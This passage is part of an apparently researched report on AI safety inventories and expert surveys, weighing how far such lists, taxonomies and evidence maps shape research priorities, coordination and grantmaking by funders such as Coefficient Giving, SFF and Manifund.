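The order is more useful than the percentages, because the threshold for money is far easier to reach than the threshold for deaths, and Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

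The difference between the columns roughly indicates which risks lack a workable mitigation. The experts thought affordable measures would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition, but cut the chance of one from concentrated power by only about two fifths. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. One panellist argued that concentration of power persists because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

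But the evidence is weak. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a new regulator. The team also warns that a risk may show a large fall only because it started higher. Comparing proportional falls reduces that problem, but experts may still have been rating different mitigations.

All the panellists also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Even these risks were far from a consensus, though random choices would have given each risk only 12.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but 20th for severity. A funder could get quite different priorities from the same experts by changing the question.

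The surveyed experts mostly gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility for acting on AI risks, and gave the people affected by AI 2 or 3. Where workable measures against a risk are lacking, the remedy may therefore be legislation rather than grants.

### Problems that research alone won't solve

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, make a similar distinction for the procedures that organisations use to manage risk. They reviewed the literature on five stages, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unresolved problems at each stage into three types:

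- Scientists or engineers have not agreed on an answer.
- AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management.
- People agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

For each problem, they also name who is best placed to address it, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. They do not propose solutions because they think the people closest to a problem will propose better ones.

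The right remedy depends on the type of problem. Research grants suit a scientific disagreement, a conflict with existing standards needs negotiation between standards bodies, and poor implementation may need inspections or penalties. A funder who treated all three as research gaps could pay for research on something that companies already know how to do.

Readers can misread lists of problems in the opposite direction from lists of solutions, by taking few entries as a sign that a subject is in good shape. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the subject may instead be so poorly understood that nobody can yet state its problems clearly. Few entries can therefore be a sign of neglect in their list, as in GRASP, but the number alone is not enough to tell in either case.

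### Model alignment, from 1% to most of the field

Model alignment makes up only about 1% of the MIT database, yet alignment, broadly understood, is the subject of most of the Shallow Review.

Most of the difference comes from the sources. Four of the 13 documents are official guidance, a draft code of practice or proposed legislation, and Saeri and colleagues count 399 rows from them, or 48%. Gipiškis and colleagues compiled another of the 13 to support regulation and safety standards. People who write such documents tend to recommend actions that officials can check, and it is easier to check that a company tested its model before release than that it gave the model good values. The Shallow Review draws on research papers and forum posts and mostly excludes policy, so alignment was bound to dominate it.

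Some of the remaining difference comes from how the inventories label their entries. The MIT database's two other subcategories for safeguards in models and their outputs, Model Safety Engineering and Content Safety Controls, have 60 rows between them. Moving all 60 into alignment would raise alignment's share of the database from 1% to about 8%, still far below its share of the Shallow Review. Some of the Shallow Review's agendas also concern testing, which the MIT team counts separately.

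The experts' answers suggest that alignment is important but hard to advance with a modest grant. In the IAPS survey, eliciting latent knowledge scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Iterated distillation and amplification, a plan to use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, scored 4.00 and 3.22. Neither is on the list of the 15 most promising topics, though the list does include related work on controlling untrusted models and on conflicts between values.

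Misalignment also ranked outside the top five risks for average severity in the Delphi study. Its rank is probably too low, because the definition of the leading risk, dangerous capabilities, includes harm from misaligned systems. Experts who worried about a deceptive AI could have counted that risk under either heading.

The 1% figure is therefore no reason to fund alignment research. The importance ratings are a better reason, but they support funding long projects with uncertain results, rather than a gap that is cheap to fill and that everyone else has overlooked.

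### Security, multi-agent systems and affected communities

The pattern is reversed for security. Eleven of the MIT database's 13 documents recommend securing models and the computers that run them, more than twice as many as mention alignment. The Shallow Review excludes secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, so security work looks sparse in it. A map of AI safety organisations would also miss many of the companies doing this work, because they belong to the ordinary security industry.

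Respondents to the IAPS survey nevertheless saw a large unmet need. Six of the ten topics with the widest gaps between importance and tractability concerned cybersecurity or infrastructure. Only a handful of people rated each topic, and three hardware or infrastructure topics were among the ten on which respondents disagreed most. Still, the results fit a field where protection is widely recommended but few can provide it cheaply, so another list of recommended measures would not help much.

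Safety research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems interact, is more likely to be truly neglected. In its earlier count, IAPS found few papers on the topic from leading companies up to July 2024. In the survey, every topic in the multi-agent group ranked in the top 30 of 105, and two ranked in the top ten. Agreement between a paper count and an expert survey is usually good evidence because the two methods have different weaknesses. These two studies are not fully independent, though, because IAPS ran both and the survey team cites the paper count as related work. Funders have also had time to respond to both.

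The evidence also points to a gap for communities that AI systems affect. A review of 226 tools for responsible AI found few for these communities, and the San Francisco meeting named their lack of influence as a gap. The Delphi panel judged affected people and users the most vulnerable to AI risks, but one panellist warned that making affected people responsible for reducing those risks would misplace accountability. The shortage of tools may be real, but fixing it may not be the best priority if regulators or developers could prevent the harm earlier.

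### Whether experts favour their own fields

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate topics they knew well. Their answers were therefore informed, but the people judging whether $10 million would help a topic may be the ones who would apply for the money. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but researchers rating their own work would be likely to say this anyway.

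The ratings don't look like simple self-promotion, though. The four people who rated access control scored its tractability at only 2.75 on average, and topics in machine learning theory came near the bottom. The responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues can't check for bias directly. They suggest that future surveys record each respondent's field so that researchers can compare insiders' ratings with outsiders'.

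The choice of experts also limits which gaps a survey can find. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mostly through published papers, so a topic nobody had written about would have no authors to invite and, without ratings, would not appear in the results. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the original list of 105.

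The Delphi panel was broader. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it included risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and national policymakers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

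Many panellists also co-wrote the Delphi paper, and its author list overlaps heavily with those of the other projects. It includes Stephen Casper, Ian Eisenberg and Rokas Gipiškis, who are each first author of one of the source documents for the MIT mitigation database. The Oxford-led list of open problems has 29 authors, and 12 of them are also authors on the Delphi paper. Some of the agreement between these projects on priorities may therefore come from the same people giving the same opinion more than once.

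People outside this circle may raise other concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, who worried about catastrophic risks, the integration of AI with nuclear systems and governments' lack of preparation. MIT's list of 24 risks has no separate category for nuclear integration, so a panel working from that list could not have ranked it.

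## Whether inventories change coordination and funding

Compilers hope that researchers will use their inventories to avoid repeating one another's work, and that funders will use them to choose grants. People clearly use some inventories for reference. There is much less evidence that inventories affect funding, and the largest funders describe quite different ways of choosing grants.

### The case for inventories

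Hodes and Corruble want the SAFE mapping to help users find collaborators in other regions and sectors, and spot gaps that deserve research and funding. The MIT AI Risk Initiative wants a shared language so that people can compare responses to the same risk. Compilers also hope to reduce duplicated work.

Inventories could reduce duplicated work. A researcher who finds an earlier attempt in a review of research agendas can build on it or choose another problem, which might save months. But inventories mostly record finished, public work, so they can't help two teams that start the same project in the same month. A team about to spend a year on something will usually search the literature anyway. Some duplication is also worthwhile, because a second team may find a mistake in the first team's result.

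A published list of gaps can cause duplication. Suppose five funders read the same list of five equally important gaps, and each picks one at random without telling the others. On average they will cover only 3.4 of the five gaps (5 × (1 − 0.8⁵)), because some will pick the same one. If the list ranks the gaps and all five choose the top one, they will cover only that one. To avoid this, they would need to know one another's plans as well as the gaps.

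There is a stronger case that inventories make introductions easier. The launch post for AISafety.com says people often have trouble finding the right courses, communities and funders. Robertson later added a map of more than 100 in-person groups to help newcomers find the nearest one and established members meet people when travelling. Someone new to a city may have no better way to find these groups.

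Experienced people need such help less. One reader of the launch post, asked how likely they were to use the site within a year, replied "not super likely" because they already knew many of the resources, though they expected to recommend its reading guide to others. People who award large grants also tend to be well connected, so a directory can be very useful to newcomers but have little effect on funding.

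As for visible gaps, the false ones in an incomplete inventory cost little as long as funders check them before awarding a grant.

A shared vocabulary saves the most work when many organisations have to compare their rules. Comparing 13 frameworks directly would take 78 translations, one for each pair, while translating each into a common taxonomy takes only 13. However, MIT, GRASP, the OECD and the UK government all have their own categories, and each new vocabulary meant to be shared adds another to translate. Translating between four taxonomies is still easier than translating between dozens of frameworks.

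### The case against

The most serious objection to inventories is that they favour work that is easy to describe, a bias Arb Research admits in its own review. If funders followed such a review closely, well-described research agendas would get more money, produce more papers and fill even more of the next edition, while people with promising but half-formed ideas would have nothing to list.

Other ways of finding projects have the same bias, since grant applicants also have to describe their ideas. People who know the applicant may do better. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's case for giving part-time grantmakers their own budgets, argues that network, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker can see. Part-time grantmakers can notice opportunities through personal contacts, while an inventory helps a funder find strangers who have already published something. The two methods work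 well together, and the bias becomes a serious problem only if a funder replaces personal contacts with an inventory.

Inventories may also steer newcomers towards crowded subjects. A student who reads the Shallow Review will find 44 outputs on sparse coding, with plenty of researchers to contact, and much less on corrigibility. The student may well choose sparse coding, where one more person probably adds less. However, the review's staffing estimates show which subjects are crowded, and a beginner has good reasons to go where there are supervisors and jobs.

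Money can also draw people to a subject that few are working on. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and paid eight of them, according to Manifund, though many of the applicants may have had little experience of the subject.

A listing can also look like an endorsement, as when Holistic AI called the products it had listed with the OECD "approved". Disclaimers help only readers who see them, so a compiler could require vendors who advertise a listing to repeat the disclaimer beside it, which would take almost no effort. Compilers can add to the confusion too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its data and frameworks as "authoritative", yet in its guide for AI assistants it calls the mitigation taxonomy preliminary.

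Finally, inventories have multiplied, and some now collect other inventories. AISafety.com's launch post calls the site a "list-of-lists", Arb Research uses nearly the same phrase for the Shallow Review, and MIT built the Navigator to bring its own datasets together. Research on international development has gone further, and *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) recognises the "map of maps", which contains only other maps, as a standard type.

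A list of inventories can help someone who doesn't know which one to open. Several inventories that do the same job waste effort, because volunteers have to keep all of them current and readers have to work out which one is right.

### Four levels of evidence

Which of these arguments matters most depends on what people do with inventories. Evidence about that comes in four levels, from weakest to strongest.

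| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Page views, citations and praise | People found the inventory, or liked it |
| Reported use | Somebody used it in their work |
| A decision traced to the inventory | It was one of the reasons for a particular choice |
| A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | It changed the result |

A plan to use an inventory belongs between the first and second levels, because people often don't do what they plan.

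The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes plenty of evidence at the first level. It reports more than 370,000 website users and 800,000 views, 360 citations, 5,000 newsletter followers, and links from over 1,600 websites. It has also given more than 50 talks and presentations, including some at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

These numbers show that the initiative is well known, but they cover all its work, most of which concerns risks, incidents and laws. The initiative says its site is among the top results for searches about AI risks and incidents, and visitors viewed about two pages each on average, so many may never have opened the mitigation database. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 is among the works that cite the initiative, but it must have cited the group's earlier work, because the mitigation database did not exist yet and later used the report as one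 of its 13 sources.

In a discussion on Manifund's funding page for AISafety.info, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, Steven Kaas reported that the site, which answers questions about AI risk, had 15,000 visitors in 30 days. He thought the number didn't "say much about the longer term". Traffic to an inventory is similarly limited as evidence of its effect, because many visitors may only glance at it, while a single official might use it to write a regulation.

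### MIT's testimonials

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also publishes six testimonials that mix praise with reports of use. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, calls the risk repository "a valuable database". A vice president at the defence contractor Leidos calls it "monumental" and a "one-stop shop". Neither mentions a decision that the repository affected.

Two of the other testimonials are more specific. Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, says the repository lets her organisation match real incidents to MIT's framework and track patterns. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI says his company's Harmonized Controls Framework connects more than 100 regulations and 80 risk scenarios with more than 100 governance controls. He says MIT's mitigation taxonomy "informed how we organized our control mappings". His is the only one of the six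 testimonials that describes using the mitigation taxonomy.

Eisenberg's Unified Control Framework, however, is one of the database's 13 sources, and he co-wrote the MIT group's survey of experts. There is no reason to doubt that Credo AI used the taxonomy, but he would probably have known about the database even if it had reached nobody beyond the group and its collaborators. Some of the ideas Credo AI took from MIT may also have been his originally.

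His testimonial is therefore good evidence of reported use but weak evidence that the database reaches new people. It supports the argument for a shared vocabulary, because a company avoided some of the work of inventing categories. It doesn't directly address research funding. A testimonial would be much stronger evidence if it came from a company with no part in the database and described a control that the company would otherwise have left out.

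The MIT initiative also chooses which users to quote on its page. Users who searched the database and gave up are unlikely to write in, and the initiative would have little reason to publish their complaints. A survey of a random sample of visitors would correct for this. It could ask what they were looking for, whether they found it and what they did next.

### How funders choose projects

If inventories guided large grants, they would probably appear in funders' accounts of how they work. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has described its methods twice in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff, gives three routes to a grant:

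- Somebody sends in a proposal, often in answer to a public call, and the staff may help to reshape it.
- The staff renew an earlier grant, sometimes with a much larger budget.
- The staff identify a gap themselves, look for a founder and help that person start a new organisation.

The post says that Coefficient has shifted towards the third route because many important gaps have not attracted good applications. The gaps it names include a credible scorecard for AI companies, more auditors and better technology for verifying agreements. To free up staff, Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals.

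Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September, describes a similar change. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. Neither account mentions an inventory. Staff could still use one without mentioning it, but both accounts emphasise the staff's own judgement.

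Other funders work in different ways. The table draws on Manifund's bulletin as well as Coefficient's own description.

| Funder | How it finds projects | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly its own research, plus some calls for proposals | Full-time staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly its own research, plus occasional calls | Staff, who advise wealthy donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Open applications | Part-time recommenders, 12 of them in 2026 |
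| Lightcone Commons | Open applications, and others imported from similar sites | 15 part-time evaluators |
| Manifund | Public proposals that anyone can post | Individuals with their own budgets |

SFF also relies on individual judgement at an earlier stage. About 40 people can each approve small, fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and a project that gets one is guaranteed a place in the next main round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant.

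In its 2026 round, SFF expected to give $2–4 million through a track for projects on freedom, but recommended about $31 million. An inventory that sorted projects into SFF's three tracks would have been a poor guide to where the money went.

Coefficient's public calls for research come closer to using an inventory. A 2025 call offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Description*, an entry that a language model has checked against its source. Existing reviews of the field may have helped in choosing those areas. The 2025 Shallow Review came out too late to be used, but earlier editions were available.

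Junior staff at funders may be the most likely users of inventories. MATS, a research training programme, offers fellows a placement called *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, where they can investigate grants, look for possible new organisations and help plan future funding calls. Someone new to that job could well start with a list of research agendas.

Some funders coordinate by pooling their money, which avoids the problem of each funder choosing separately from the same list. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, has more than £27 million, and Manifund names Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the project's backers.

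Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others also ran a joint call in 2026 for up to $10 million of research on multi-agent safety. A count of papers and a survey of experts had both identified this subject as a gap by 2025, so the call could be an example of an inventory influencing funders. But the order of events is the only evidence for this, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, judging by its name, would probably have been interested in how AI systems cooperate without a survey.

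### What an inventory could save a funder

Coefficient says that limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. An inventory might save some of that time, but only in finding projects. For example, if a grant took 50 hours of staff time, five to find the project and 45 to investigate it and agree terms, a perfect inventory could save at most five hours, or 10%. It would save nothing on renewals, because the staff already know the organisation.

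Finding founders for new organisations takes far more time per dollar granted, so a better directory could save more time there. But a directory lists only where people have worked and perhaps what they have written, so funders would still have to find out who would be good at running an organisation and who is willing to leave a well-paid job to do it.

Funders also have information that no public inventory can include. The recruitment post lists access to private information about grantees as one of Coefficient's advantages. An exchange in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* shows how this complicates coordination. A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF named five well-known organisations that could use another $10 million, and wondered why Coefficient hadn't simply given them more if grantmakers were so scarce.

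The Coefficient grantmaker gave several possible reasons. An organisation may want money from other funders, or its extra work may be good but below Coefficient's standard. It may have made new plans since its last grant, or be waiting for a review. It may also just have received a large grant that the commenter had not heard about.

Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each organisation. An up-to-date list of grants could deal with the last reason, and organisations could publish how much more money they need. But Coefficient might not want to announce that a group fell below its standard, and the group might prefer that it didn't. Funders therefore coordinate partly through private conversations, which a public list can't replace.

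### Why paying for an inventory proves little

Coefficient Giving paid for the Shallow Review, the Future of Life Institute supported GRASP, and SFF pays most of the costs of AISafety.com. These funders may have wanted to help other people, so their support doesn't show that they intended to use the inventories to guide their own grants. For example, the Shallow Review is partly for new researchers, and Coefficient spends a lot on training and recruiting them, so it could consider the review a success even if none of its own staff read it.

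The Future of Life Institute may likewise have wanted officials to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. Hodes and Corruble say the project was planned for AI Safety Connect, an event at the Paris summit in February 2025, which suggests it was meant mainly for officials and others at the summit.

The payments show that someone at each funder expected the inventory to be useful. But to show that it guided a grant, a funder would have to name the grant and explain what the inventory contributed. Even then, the funder might have reason to exaggerate because it paid for the inventory.

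### Lists made for donors

Some inventories are designed to guide donors, so their effects should be easier to trace. AI Safety GiveWiki ranks projects by combining donation records from more than 200 donors with later evaluations of the projects. *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* reports that about 50 donors, with $614,401 to give between them, wanted to use the ranking. It estimates that a donor who registered past donations might redirect "probably < 10%" of the $614,401, or less than about $61,000, to a better project.

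The estimate is unusually transparent because it separates the money donors have from the part a recommendation might influence, but it is still a forecast based on what donors said they wanted to do. Showing that the ranking changed their decisions would require data on their actual donations and some indication of what they had planned to support before they saw it.

The website grantmaking.ai both lists projects and takes their applications for grants. *Find funding fast* describes its makers' aim as a comprehensive public repository of places to donate, with each project's funding needs, track record, references and endorsements. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, they promised to make all applications, reviews and funding decisions public. The first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. These grants can be traced to the list because each project had to apply there.

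The weakness of this evidence is that the list came with a budget. The donor behind the round might have given the same million to similar projects without a website, and other funders might have supported some of the 33. The round shows that money was scarce at this level, since reviewers endorsed 91 of the applications and at least 58 of those got nothing. Coefficient has the opposite problem, as it has money to give but too little staff time to investigate projects.

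Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund, so evaluators with more money can consider a project without making its founder fill in another form. This clearly helps coordination, but the benefit comes from a list of people asking for money rather than a map of the field. Lightcone Commons had not published its first results by 1 November 2026. Once it does, anyone could count how many of the imported applications got a grant.

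### Evidence maps in health and international development

Funders of research in health and international development have used similar inventories for longer. An *evidence and gap map* is usually a grid, with types of programme down the side and outcomes along the top. Each cell holds the studies of how that programme affects that outcome. In a map on homelessness, for example, a user can click on the cell for addiction support and housing stability to see whether anyone has studied how one affects the other. Cells with more studies have larger bubbles, and colours show the type of study and how much confidence the compilers have in it.

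White and colleagues, who work at several organisations that make such maps, recommend a comprehensive search with written rules for what to include. A map usually takes six to 12 months to make. Like AI safety inventories, most of these maps show what evidence exists but not the findings. Unlike the inventories, they list studies of whether something works. Few makers of responsible AI tools have published such studies, so a similar map of AI safeguards would have many empty cells. A map that is almost entirely empty doesn't help anyone choose which cell to fill first.

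*The Global Evidence Mapping Initiative*, which concerns medical research, suggests that a funding agency could use a map to look up existing studies when it receives an application. For instance, if somebody applied to study a drug for muscle stiffness after a brain injury, the agency could see who had already tested it. *Evidence and gap maps* also lists this among the ways people use maps. Neither paper reports how many applications an agency accepted or rejected because of a map.

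White and colleagues say that the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, commissioned a map of research on violence against children "based on the results" of a broader map on child welfare. This is stronger evidence than MIT's testimonials because it traces a decision to an inventory. The example is somewhat limited, though, because the decision was to commission another map, and UNICEF had also supported the first one. White and colleagues do not say whether UNICEF would have commissioned the second map without the first.

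Their other examples are of reported or intended uses of maps. The UK's Youth Endowment Fund commissioned a map of ways to prevent youth crime as the start of a research programme. The charity Giving Evidence uses maps to warn its clients when nothing is known about the programmes they support. A map for Uganda brought together more than 500 evaluations, many of which had rarely been used because they were hard to find. The Ugandan case is most like the AI safety field, since the evaluations existed but were scattered.

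The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) goes further by tracking what happens to the research it funds. 3ie's *Evidence use* says that this monitoring begins at the start of each study, review or map. Staff then write short accounts of cases where they can confirm what contributed to the evidence being used. One describes how an evaluation of a reading programme informed South Africa's response to poor literacy. AI safety inventories could copy this practice, because recording a decision when it happens is easier than reconstructing it years later.

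A presentation by 3ie sorts the uses it recorded from 2013 to March 2020 into seven types, such as changing the design of a programme, closing one that doesn't work, expanding a successful one or informing a discussion. These categories are worth borrowing because they separate decisions from discussions. But the totals count uses of evidence maps together with uses of evaluations, reviews and working papers. An evaluation that finds a programme useless gives a minister a reason to close it, while a map only shows that the evaluation exists. Maps may therefore account for few of the recorded decisions.

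The same presentation shows that large imbalances can persist in a field that maps its evidence. Transport and storage received 10.5% of the aid that donors assigned to particular sectors between 2008 and 2017, but had 0.8% of the impact evaluations. Health received 7.1% of the aid and had 25.3% of the evaluations. Some of this difference is reasonable, since it is much easier to give a medicine to half of a group of patients than to build a road for half of a region. Identifying the imbalance was not enough to remove it, though the figures don't show whether it would have been worse without maps.

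White and Welch (2022), in *Research—What is it good for?*, write that journal articles and conference talks will not reach decision-makers, and that a plain-language summary is of little use if it stays on a website. Their organisation, the Campbell Collaboration, therefore looks for commissioners who intend to use its reviews themselves. *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* similarly recommends involving the intended users from the planning stage.

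Most AI safety inventories begin with a compiler who hopes that people will read them. Working with a funder from the start would make it more likely that someone used the result, but it would also give the funder influence over the categories. White and colleagues warn that the people consulted tend to ask for more categories because they want to see "their interventions" named. A map commissioned by one AI company or one large donor could reflect that sponsor's view of the field.

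### How to measure the effect

The strongest evidence would come from a comparison, and one looks practical at Lightcone Commons, which hopes to run a funding round every month. Its organisers could attach the relevant inventory entries to a random half of the applications and have evaluators assess the rest as usual. They could then compare how long assessments took in each group and how often applicants whom the evaluators had never met received funding.

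That experiment would test whether inventories help funders assess projects, but not whether they help funders notice gaps. To test that, a compiler who had found 20 apparent gaps could publish ten at random immediately and hold back the others for a year. If inventories guide funding, more new grants should go to the published ten. Twenty gaps are enough to detect only a large effect, and some funders would notice the unpublished gaps by themselves. Holding back a real gap could also delay work on it, so the compiler should publish the most urgent gaps at once and leave them out of the experiment.
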